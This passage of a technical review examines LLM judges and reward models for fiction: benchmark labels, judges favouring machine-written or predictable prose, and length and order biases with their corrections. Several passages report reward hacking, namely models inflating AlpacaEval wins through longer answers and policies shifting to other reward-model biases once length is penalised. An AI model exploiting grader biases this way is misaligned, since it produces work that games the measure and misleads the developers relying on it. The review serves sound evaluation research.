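Newer judges have done only slightly better on these pairs. In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested judges on 263 of the pairs, drawn from both languages and shown in both orders (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*). With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The older Qwen3-32B did best, at 63.9% with its reasoning mode on. The margin of error on so few pairs is about 6 points, so the ranking of these judges is uncertain.

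Model graders with similar overall accuracy can fail for different reasons. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory answers on 62% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two texts. Each contradictory pair counts as half right, so an overall accuracy of 58.4% means the model was right on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent, which were perhaps the easier ones. Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory answers on only 11% of pairs but was right on about 57% of the rest. DeepSeek's judgments would probably improve if they were less sensitive to order, whereas Kimi's are already fairly stable but often differ from the annotators'.

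### Model votes that people checked

*StoryAlign* introduces StoryRMB, a set of 1,133 items, each with a prompt and four stories that average about 3,000 words. In the May 2026 scores, GPT-4o led the prompted judges with 66.3%, followed by Grok 3 with 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 56.8%. Several reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, including InternLM2-20B-Reward at 21.3% and QRM-Llama3.1-8B at 14.9%.

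*StoryAlign* also introduced StoryReward, a scalar reward model for stories trained on about 100,000 pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.3% to 61.4% but remained behind GPT-4o and Grok 3.

How well these scores reflect human preference depends on the labels, which the researchers produced in three ways. In 509 items, one story is by a Reddit user and three are by language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators, who were students of English, only to confirm this. They started with 600 such items and dropped only the 91 where the annotators were unsure, which implies that the annotators never rejected the human story.

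That is surprising, because Tutone and colleagues' raters found human and machine stories about equally creative, and the Villanova readers preferred the machine ones. Perhaps these Reddit stories were better than the machine stories every time, but the annotators may also have deferred to the answer they were shown.

The other 624 items contain only machine-written stories. Four language models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored each story, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. People ranked the stories themselves in the 230 items where the average tau was below 0.6. In the other 394, annotators saw the models' combined ranking and only had to confirm it. If they couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.

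People ranked the stories from scratch in only 20% of the benchmark. In the 394 items where they checked a ranking, the label largely reflects the rankings of four language models, which favours any grader that ranks stories similarly. These labels also favour language models in general, because these are the items on which different models' rankings agreed.

*StoryAlign* reports a separate check of a widely used procedure in which a language model scores each story. The procedure picked the labelled winner in 94% of the items where every story was machine-written, but in only 54% of the items where a human wrote the winner. Readers seldom agree with one another 94% of the time, so the labels on the all-machine items probably reflect a good deal of language models' taste.

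StoryReward's training data should help it on the 509 benchmark items where the human story is assumed to be the right answer. About 30,000 of its training pairs contain a human story and a machine's rewrite, with the human version always marked as better, and many of its human stories come from the same forum as the benchmark's. It lags behind on items where all the stories are machine-written, and *StoryAlign* suggests that it still has difficulty picking the best of several similar machine-written stories.

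### Why the benchmarks disagree

The scores for StoryRMB look lower than they should beside the others, because finding the best of four stories is harder than finding the better of two. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion. Suppose that, for a given grader, the best story has strength s and the other three have strength 1. The grader then picks the best story with probability

s / (s + 1) from a pair, and s / (s + 3) from a set of four.

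GPT-4o's 66.3% gives s ≈ 5.9, which corresponds to about 86% on pairs, and StoryReward's 75.0% corresponds to 90%. Conversely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% on LitBench would correspond to 47% on sets of four. The conversion is crude because rejected stories vary in quality, but it suggests that StoryRMB is the easiest of the three benchmarks and WritingPreferenceBench the hardest.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | StoryRMB |
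| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models | Language models, plus a Reddit user in 509 items |
| Source of the label | Reddit votes | Trained annotators' scores | Mostly model rankings or an assumed human winner, which people checked |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Best prompted judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73% (July 2025) | Doubao-1.5-Pro, 68.7% in English (January 2026) | GPT-4o, 66.3% (May 2026) |
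| Best reward model | Llama 8B trained on LitBench, 78% (July 2025) | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, 81.8% in English (January 2026) | StoryReward-Qwen, 75.0% (May 2026) |

Ying and colleagues argue that their scores were low because reward models mostly learn to detect errors, which their screening removed. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit LitBench well. Fein and colleagues found that grammatical mistakes and incoherence were not typical of the losing stories in LitBench, yet prompted judges reached 70% or more.

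Disagreement among readers doesn't explain graders' poor performance on WritingPreferenceBench either. Its preferred English texts average 2.9 points out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, and a majority of annotators had to agree on each pair, so a grader should be able to reach fairly high accuracy. But the labels represent unusually few people. Only four annotators judged the English texts, after the same training and with the same scoring guide. A grader could fail to predict their preferences and still predict those of many other readers.

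Graders trained on one kind of label have so far not done well on the others, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure a single underlying quality. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five sets of pairs that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu released in 2025, which are mostly machine-written drafts and edited versions of them. The model scored 66.8% on one set and between 47.2% and 53.8% on the other four. WQRM, a writing-quality reward model by the same three researchers, scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, slightly worse than guessing.

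Differences in the texts could explain some of these failures even if readers' tastes were the same everywhere. A model trained on Reddit fiction has examples of amateurs' faults, such as too many characters, but may miss the faults of fluent machine prose. Whatever the cause, a high score on one benchmark is not a reason to trust a grader on another kind of text or for another audience. Labels from professional screenwriters, such as those in *Rewarding Creativity*, would add another standard.

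### Where judges and people agree more

LLM judges do much better in some recent results, but on easier questions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) used a judge to rate stories on separate measures of quality and diversity instead of choosing an overall favourite. On 100 human-annotated samples, the judge agreed with the annotators 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

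The judge agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with one another on quality, and slightly more on diversity. The October 2026 paper attributes the second result to its method, which compared the judge with the annotators' combined verdict rather than with individual annotators. The percentages also include chance agreement, which can be high if most stories get the same mark on a measure.

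Ranking language models is also easier than choosing between two particular stories, because errors partly cancel when a judge's scores are averaged over many stories. *POLARIS*, a paper on training small models to write long stories, compared three judges in June 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 ranked the writing models almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.98. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent, and its results depended on the scoring method. It rated Claude Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.4-mini when scoring stories against a rubric, at 83.0 to 74.9, but gave Opus a win rate of only 9% in pairwise comparison.

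The comparison in *POLARIS* used no human labels. Two judges that rank models in the same order may both be right or may share a bias, and their agreement alone doesn't show which is true.

### Choosing among machine-written drafts

Training requires a grader to rank drafts from the same policy. None of the three benchmarks tests exactly this, but Fein and colleagues and *StoryAlign* each report a smaller experiment that comes close.

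Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked them with the reward model that had scored 78% on LitBench. They had 46 crowd workers compare the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The preprint gave the result as 57% against 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge on LitBench, did no better than chance.

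The best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two typical drafts, so an advantage of 56.4% to 43.6% is small. It is also imprecise, because the test used only 40 prompts. The 56.4% figure counts each worker's choice separately, which lowers the highest score the reward model could reach, so the drop from 78% doesn't mean that the model became 22 points worse.

*StoryAlign* reports a better result. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then picked one story per prompt. When StoryReward was compared head-to-head with other reward models, its pick ranked below the other model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

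This is better evidence for StoryReward than its 75.0% on StoryRMB, because people produced the rankings and there was no human-written story that could reveal the answer. However, it only compares StoryReward with other reward models, and most of the others in the paper score poorly on StoryRMB. StoryReward could regularly beat them and still often fail to pick the draft that readers like best.

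## The preference for machine-written and predictable prose

When model graders disagree with readers about prose, the graders often prefer text that a language model wrote. *StoryAlign* found that reward models often favour machine-written stories over human ones, and an LLM judge can do the same. This bias can affect training even though the policy writes every draft and none is compared with a human story. Some drafts resemble typical model prose more than others, and a grader that rewards the resemblance will strengthen the policy's existing habits.

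### Two hundred stories and one judge

Tutone and colleagues compared how readers and an LLM judge scored 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 machine stories of 200 to 500 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 of the machine stories. The 115 human raters saw one random story at a time, with no sign of who had written it, and scored it from 1 to 5 on overall creativity and ten related qualities. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the same stories, also without author names. It scored each quality in a separate prompt so that a high score for fluency, for example, couldn't raise the score for originality.

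The raters scored the two groups almost the same. They rated the machine stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, but the other nine differences could be due to chance. The judge rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them (effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity) the machine stories averaged 5.00. The table shows the machine stories' average minus the human stories' average.

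| Quality | Readers' gap | Judge's gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Flexibility | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| Usefulness | +0.09 | +0.54 |
| Effectiveness | +0.16 | +0.39 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The judge's gap averaged 0.40 points and the readers' 0.14. The two gaps are almost equal for overall creativity, so that score alone is poor evidence of bias. But it doesn't show that the judge is unbiased either, because the judge gave the human stories 4.90 for creativity, which left room for a gap of only 0.10. The evidence of bias is much stronger for novelty, flexibility and fluency, where the judge's gap exceeds the readers' by more than 2.5 standard errors.

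The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories among themselves. Its rank correlation with the raters (Kendall's tau) was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise, and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of any quality. These correlations are low partly because each story had only about 2.2 ratings, which makes the human averages noisy. Even an excellent judge would have had a modest correlation with them.

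Automatic metrics did no better. Tutone and colleagues tried seven, and most correlations with human ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is absent from a huge collection of web pages, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The highest correlation in the whole comparison, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration.

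The main result comes from a single, older open model, and Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that other judges may be biased to different degrees. The human baseline is also limited because the two groups of stories were written for different prompts. In addition, about 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini translated the human stories into Italian. Raters who read those translations were partly rating Gemini's prose, which may have made the two groups seem more alike than they were.

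### When a gap is a bias

A judge that prefers machine-written stories may simply be right about them. Readers sometimes prefer them too, and Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which lay readers favoured AI poems even over Shakespeare's. So the gap between two groups of texts doesn't show bias by itself. The useful quantity is

bias = judge's gap − readers' gap,

with both gaps measured on the same texts, and with the readers whom the judge is supposed to stand in for.

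Whether a grader counts as biased toward machine-written prose can depend on which readers it is compared with. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, and language models imitated passages by 50 well-known authors. The writers then judged one another's work against the models' in blind pairs, and 131 lay readers also made blind comparisons. By majority vote, the writers chose the machine's passage in 17.3% of pairs and the lay readers in 56.0%. A grader that chose the machine's passage 56% of the time would therefore show no bias relative to the lay readers, but a bias of about 39 percentage points relative to the writers.

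The experts' preference also changed after Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors. The experts then chose the machine's passage in 62.2% of pairs, and the lay readers chose it in 68.9%. A grader that usually favoured the human passage in those pairs would be biased.

In at least one literary experiment, language models showed no excess preference for machine-written prose. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 retellings, then asked people and 13 language models which text better matched the named style. Without author labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time. Matching a style is a narrower task than judging a story, and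 Queneau's book is an unusual point of comparison. Still, the result shows that the preference for machine prose depends on the task.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), the judge reversed the experts' ranking. The paper covers reviews of scientific literature, which are a long way from fiction. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's for overall usefulness, at 310 against 2490 on the Elo scale used in chess.

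Comparing a judge with human readers needs care when the data are choices instead of scores. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed an early formal measure of self-preference and applied it to chatbot conversations. The measure is the rate at which the judge agrees with people when they prefer the judge's own response, minus the rate at which it agrees when they prefer the other one. GPT-4's rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, so its bias was 0.52, the highest of eight models.

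An unbiased judge can get a number similar to that one. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90% of pairs, and people pick the better response 80% of the time. The response people pick is then the better one 97% of the time when it is GPT-4's, but only 31% of the time when it is the other. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with people at those same rates, and would have a "bias" of 0.67.

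Wataoka and colleagues' counts allow a simpler comparison. GPT-4 chose its own response in 2,012 of 2,238 pairs (90%), and people chose it in 1,960 (88%), a difference of only 2 points. Comparing shares can also mislead, since in the invented example the perfect judge would choose GPT-4's response 90% of the time and people only 74%. Using the majority vote of several readers as the label reduces this problem.

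### Recognising its own writing

One explanation for the preference is that a judge recognises its own output and favours it, a bias researchers call self-preference. Tutone and colleagues use the term, but self-preference can't explain their main result because the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote none of the stories.

The idea became prominent through Panickssery and colleagues' 2024 experiments on news summaries, in which models that were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues suspected that much of the evidence came from judges that were merely unreliable. A judge that can't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and will then sometimes choose its own bad answer by accident.

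To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, replaced it with another model's inferior answer, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. On one set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 37.6%, but only 4.9 percentage points remained after subtracting its votes for other models' inferior answers. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined stayed statistically significant.

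Some self-preference is real, but it may not depend on a judge recognising its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Telling them which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, but it should have increased the effect if they were knowingly favouring themselves.

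Labels can matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for text quality and each judge's severity, but telling a judge that a text was its own changed the score. The models Haverals and Martin tested, like human readers, gave passages lower marks when they were labeled AI-generated. A judge of fiction that recognized a story as machine-written without a label might well score it lower too.

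### Favouring predictable text

A second possibility is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. The standard measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity under that model, so a judge that prefers predictable text would favour its own output even without recognising it.

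Wataoka and colleagues found support for this in six open models. Most chose the lower-perplexity response more often than people did, and for most of them it made little difference whether the response was their own. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the largest measured bias. Later results fit the explanation less well. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among only the outputs each judge found most predictable. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the result was still 1.48 for programming tasks, but only 1.03 for medical conversations.

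For fiction, Tutone and colleagues found that the judge's scores on all 11 qualities fell as perplexity rose. Human ratings also fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.23 for effectiveness, so readers share some of the judge's preference. Among the machine-written stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity, so the overall pattern may come largely from the difference between human and machine stories. The machine-only result is more relevant to training, but it is weak evidence because the judge gave those stories almost identical scores.

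*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examined whether post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, creates a preference for predictable stories. The study followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

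Post-training made the writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity) for two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, scoring each family's text with the other family's base model. Surprise fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2. For Zephyr, it fell by about 25% after supervised fine-tuning, from 2.105 to 1.581, which is a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9.

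The judging hardly changed in that direction. For each judge, they fitted the equation

P(choose x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge leans towards the more predictable story. When judges were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the fully trained model. On an average pair, its lean towards the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's b went from +0.024 to +0.076, away from predictable stories. The data can't rule out a somewhat larger shift towards predictability, but the upper bound is about 5 percentage points even for the pairs that differed most.

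The study covered two small model families, and every pair of stories mixed different stages of training, so a preference for a later stage's writing could hide a preference for predictability. No judge read stories from its own family. The study is good evidence against a large effect of post-training on this one preference in small judges, but it provides little evidence about the frontier models that developers would use as judges today.

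The wording of the question mattered far more. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested judges on pairs of an intact story and a copy with its words shuffled. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the shuffled copy 87% of the time when asked which text was "more creative", but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better". All five post-trained judges failed this test with "creative" and passed it with "better". A developer who asks a small judge to assess creativity may therefore be rewarding text just for being strange.

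Predictability is also hard to separate from quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from the trained Zephyr model in two ways. They raised its sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, and they selected the least predictable of its ordinary stories. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was the less predictable one. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs, and a judge that made the same choices would not be biased.

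### Habits that models share

The remaining explanation is that judge models and writing models have learned similar styles, so a judge favours machine prose whichever model wrote it. This fits Tutone and colleagues' result best, because one company's judge favoured stories by five other companies' models.

The clearest evidence that models prefer machine-written prose comes from outside fiction. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, then chose between machine and human descriptions. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing. People preferred the human descriptions, choosing GPT-4's only 36% of the time.

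Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed these results to see whether models favoured their own descriptions in particular. The analysis allows for the fact that some models write more appealing text and some choose machine text more readily:

share = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model).

Over all three kinds of text, γ was 0.019, or about 2 points, within the range of chance. The design would almost certainly have detected a γ of 5 points. For the film summaries, the closest of the three to stories, γ was a less certain 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 12. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can recompute every number from Laurito and colleagues' public data.

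Some apparent self-preference may also be a preference for a particular style. According to Żatuchin's literature review, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half on open-ended tasks. The review also reports that in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges that never scored their own output still favoured their model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

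A learned style is not necessarily predictable. In The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich describes giving GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. The models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. Such sentences are presumably hard to predict, so the models seem to have responded to their literary style.

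If models from different companies share these habits, a developer can't remove the bias by choosing a judge from a different company than the policy. Doing so should reduce the preference for the policy's own family, but both models may still favour the same machine style. Averaging several judges has the same limit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses several judges as its baseline, so its comparison can't detect a preference they all share, which only human readers can reveal.

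## Length, order and leniency biases, and how they are corrected

A preference for machine-written prose is difficult to correct because nobody knows exactly which features of the prose cause it. Length and order biases are easier to study. A developer can check how a judge's verdicts vary with word count, or show the judge the same two stories in the opposite order and see how the verdict changes. Leniency can also be measured if people have scored some of the same texts. Correcting these biases is harder than measuring them because most corrections also remove something useful.

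### Why length is hard to separate from quality

*OffsetBias* (2024) contains a test item that asks for "a quick story" with the words "sailors" and "boat". One of the two answers is a full adventure with a lost island, a treasure map and a dragon. Judges chose it over the shorter answer for being more detailed and engaging. Those would be good reasons if the prompt hadn't asked for a quick story, but because it did, the choice counts as a mistake. Scenes, characters and descriptions all take words, so a grader that favors detail will tend to choose longer stories.

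Readers' votes also correlate with length. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that r/WritingPrompts stories with a score of at least 10 were on average 1.30 times as long as lower-scoring ones. Writers who put in more effort may write stories that are both longer and better, or readers may enjoy the length itself. The votes alone can't separate these explanations.

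A simple way to measure length bias comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images:

length bias = accuracy when people preferred the longer answer − accuracy when they preferred the shorter one.

A judge that always chose the longer text would score +100 points on this measure. But the measure can also make an unbiased judge look biased, as can Wataoka and colleagues' measure of self-preference. Suppose the longer story is better in 65% of pairs and readers pick the better story 80% of the time. A judge that ignored length and always picked the better story would then score about +20 points. The problem disappears if the longer story is better in exactly half the pairs, so the measure is safest on a length-balanced test such as LitBench.

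The measured effect of length on scores for creative text varies in size and direction. *PREFINE* (2025), which generates stories for individual readers, found that differences in length had little effect on how often a judge chose a story plot. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, tested models on 1,302 Chinese writing instructions and found that longer outputs tended to get lower scores. Many of these instructions specify an approximate word count, so extra length may have been a fault. Developers can't assume that a grader of fiction favours long stories, so they have to measure its length bias on the kind of story the policy will write.

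### Correcting the score by regression

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length bias. AlpacaEval tests chat assistants by having GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its creators did not correct for length at first, because people had a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could score much higher by giving longer answers, in ways that people would probably not have rewarded.

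Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term),

where the length term is φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences).

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word counts for less. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the equation, then recalculating the win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

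The terms inside the brackets add up to the log-odds of winning, ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A story that is one standard deviation longer than another of equal quality then wins σ(0.5), or about 62%, of comparisons instead of 50%. Because tanh levels off, even a far longer story of equal quality would win only about 66%. The correction subtracts the length effect from the observed log-odds. If the story that is one standard deviation longer wins 70% of the time, its log-odds are 0.85, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.35, which is a corrected win rate of about 59%.

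This correction made AlpacaEval's results much less sensitive to length. One GPT-4 model had won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The drawback for fiction is that setting the length term to zero also removes any effect of length that readers share. Fitting the same equation to readers' choices and subtracting only the difference between the two length terms would match the definition of evaluator bias more closely. If a standard deviation of length adds 0.5 to the grader's log-odds and 0.3 to the readers', the bias is 0.2, and the longer story in the example should win about 57% of the time instead of 62%. This requires human judgments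 of the same pairs, which are expensive to collect.

A correction may also fail on texts unlike those used to fit it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to a new set of texts raised one reward model's correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Two other reward models, whose training had already left them with little length bias, showed no significant change.

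### Matching pairs and penalising length

Like LitBench's length pruning, matching changes the data instead of the scores. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* sorted stories into bands by length and balanced the high- and low-scoring stories within each band, which reduced the ratio of their average lengths from 1.30 to 1.004. A general preference for long stories does not help a reward model trained on matched data.

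To make longer and shorter stories win equally often, Fein and colleagues had to discard at least 30.5% of their pairs, because the longer story had won 65.25% of the time. In all the pairs that make up this minimum, readers had chosen the longer story, in some cases presumably because they liked the detail. Dubois and colleagues tried a related method, which averages a model's win rate on its longer answers with its win rate on its shorter ones. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, hardly better than with no correction, and the result becomes unstable if one of the two groups is small.

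A length penalty lowers the policy's reward without changing the grader. *POLARIS* applies one only when a story's length falls outside a band around the length the prompt requests, or around the length of a reference story if the prompt doesn't specify one. For a request of 2,000 words, it doesn't penalise stories of 1,650 to 2,600 words. A story of 1,320 words, a fifth below the lower limit, gets a penalty of 0.2. This seems sensible for fiction, because the prompt defines what is too long. However, a grader that overvalues length can still push the policy towards the top of the band.

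Training can also make stories shorter. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* added a penalty to its GRPO reward to keep the average length close to the original model's, because training had shortened the outputs, which would have distorted the comparison between models. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains a separate reward model to assess whether a text's length suits the request. It puts the length and quality rewards on a comparable scale so that length can't outweigh quality.

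Length penalties can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO on general instructions, subtracting from each reward an amount proportional to the answer's length in tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both.

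Lamparth and colleagues explain that a reward model has several biases at once, and blocking one increases the incentive to exploit the others. A policy that can no longer gain by adding words might use more ornate ones instead, although they did not test fiction. They also prove that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of texts can't show whether a bias has gone or another has taken its place. To find out, a developer has to train a policy with the corrected reward, or use it to select texts, and see what else changes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

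### Judging both orders

Order bias shows up when a judge compares the same pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. On 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the two verdicts conflicted 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Order bias also depends on the kind of text. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on summaries, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least affected, with 142 order-dependent cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908, and in 794 of them it favoured whichever summary came second. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of Chen and colleagues' creative-writing pairs. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), judges ranked five humorous texts at once. Llama 70B gave the first text the lowest rank in 39% of cases and Qwen 72B did so in 67%, compared with 20% by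 chance. When they ranked texts by persuasiveness, the figures were 16% and 37%.

People have order biases too. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and they chose the first about 58% of the time. The organisers had selected difficult cases, where position probably matters more. A reward model trained on human labels could learn the same bias unless someone shuffles the order of the options.

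Pointwise grading doesn't completely avoid order bias, because a judge may favour a score for its position in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that, on a five-point scale, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often and Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often.

A common correction is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only consistent verdicts. A simple model makes clear what this discards. Let d be how much better the judge finds story A than story B, and b the advantage of coming first. The log-odds that the judge chooses A are

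d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second.

If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, the two verdicts agree only when |d| is larger than |b|. The filter therefore discards pairs where the judge sees little difference between the drafts. Such pairs are common in training because the same policy writes both drafts. With a judge as inconsistent as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, getting 100 usable pairs would take about 263 pairs of drafts and 526 judgments.

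*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses this kind of filter in its policy training. The trainer adds up the verdicts from both orders and drops any pair whose total is zero. The policy then learns mainly from pairs where the judge clearly favored one story, whether or not readers would. The filter does not protect against length bias, because a judge that strongly overvalues length will choose the longer story in both orders.

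Li and colleagues, in *EnGRICH*, judged every LitBench pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy. For training, a developer can average the log-odds if the judge provides probabilities. In the simple model, the average of d + b and d − b is d, so the order bias cancels and every pair remains usable, including the close ones. Averaging takes the same two judgments per pair. In practice, b probably varies from pair to pair, so some bias would remain, and noise may mostly decide the winner of a very close pair.

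Removing an order bias does not necessarily make the judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rotated the options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. This clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. The other 4 were inconclusive.

### A consistency bonus that cancelled out

Another approach is to train a judge to be consistent in the first place. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tried this with a consistency bonus for its reasoning judges, but the bonus had almost no effect.

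For each order of a pair, the judge wrote eight completions, each ending in a verdict. A completion earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then took a majority vote among the completions for each order. If both majorities were correct, every correct completion earned an extra 1.

GRPO compares a completion only with the others in its group, which here means the eight completions for one order. Let a be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Whether the bonus applies depends on the majorities, so it is the same for the whole group. Each reward is therefore c × a, where c is 2 for a group with the bonus and 1 for a group without it. Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the group's mean and standard deviation by c, so the advantage is

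(c × a − c × mean of a) / (c × standard deviation of a) = (a − mean of a) / standard deviation of a.

The factor c cancels out. Suppose six of the eight verdicts are correct. Without the bonus, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct completion has an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one has −1.73. With the bonus, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, and the advantages are again 0.58 and −1.73. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that the program adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

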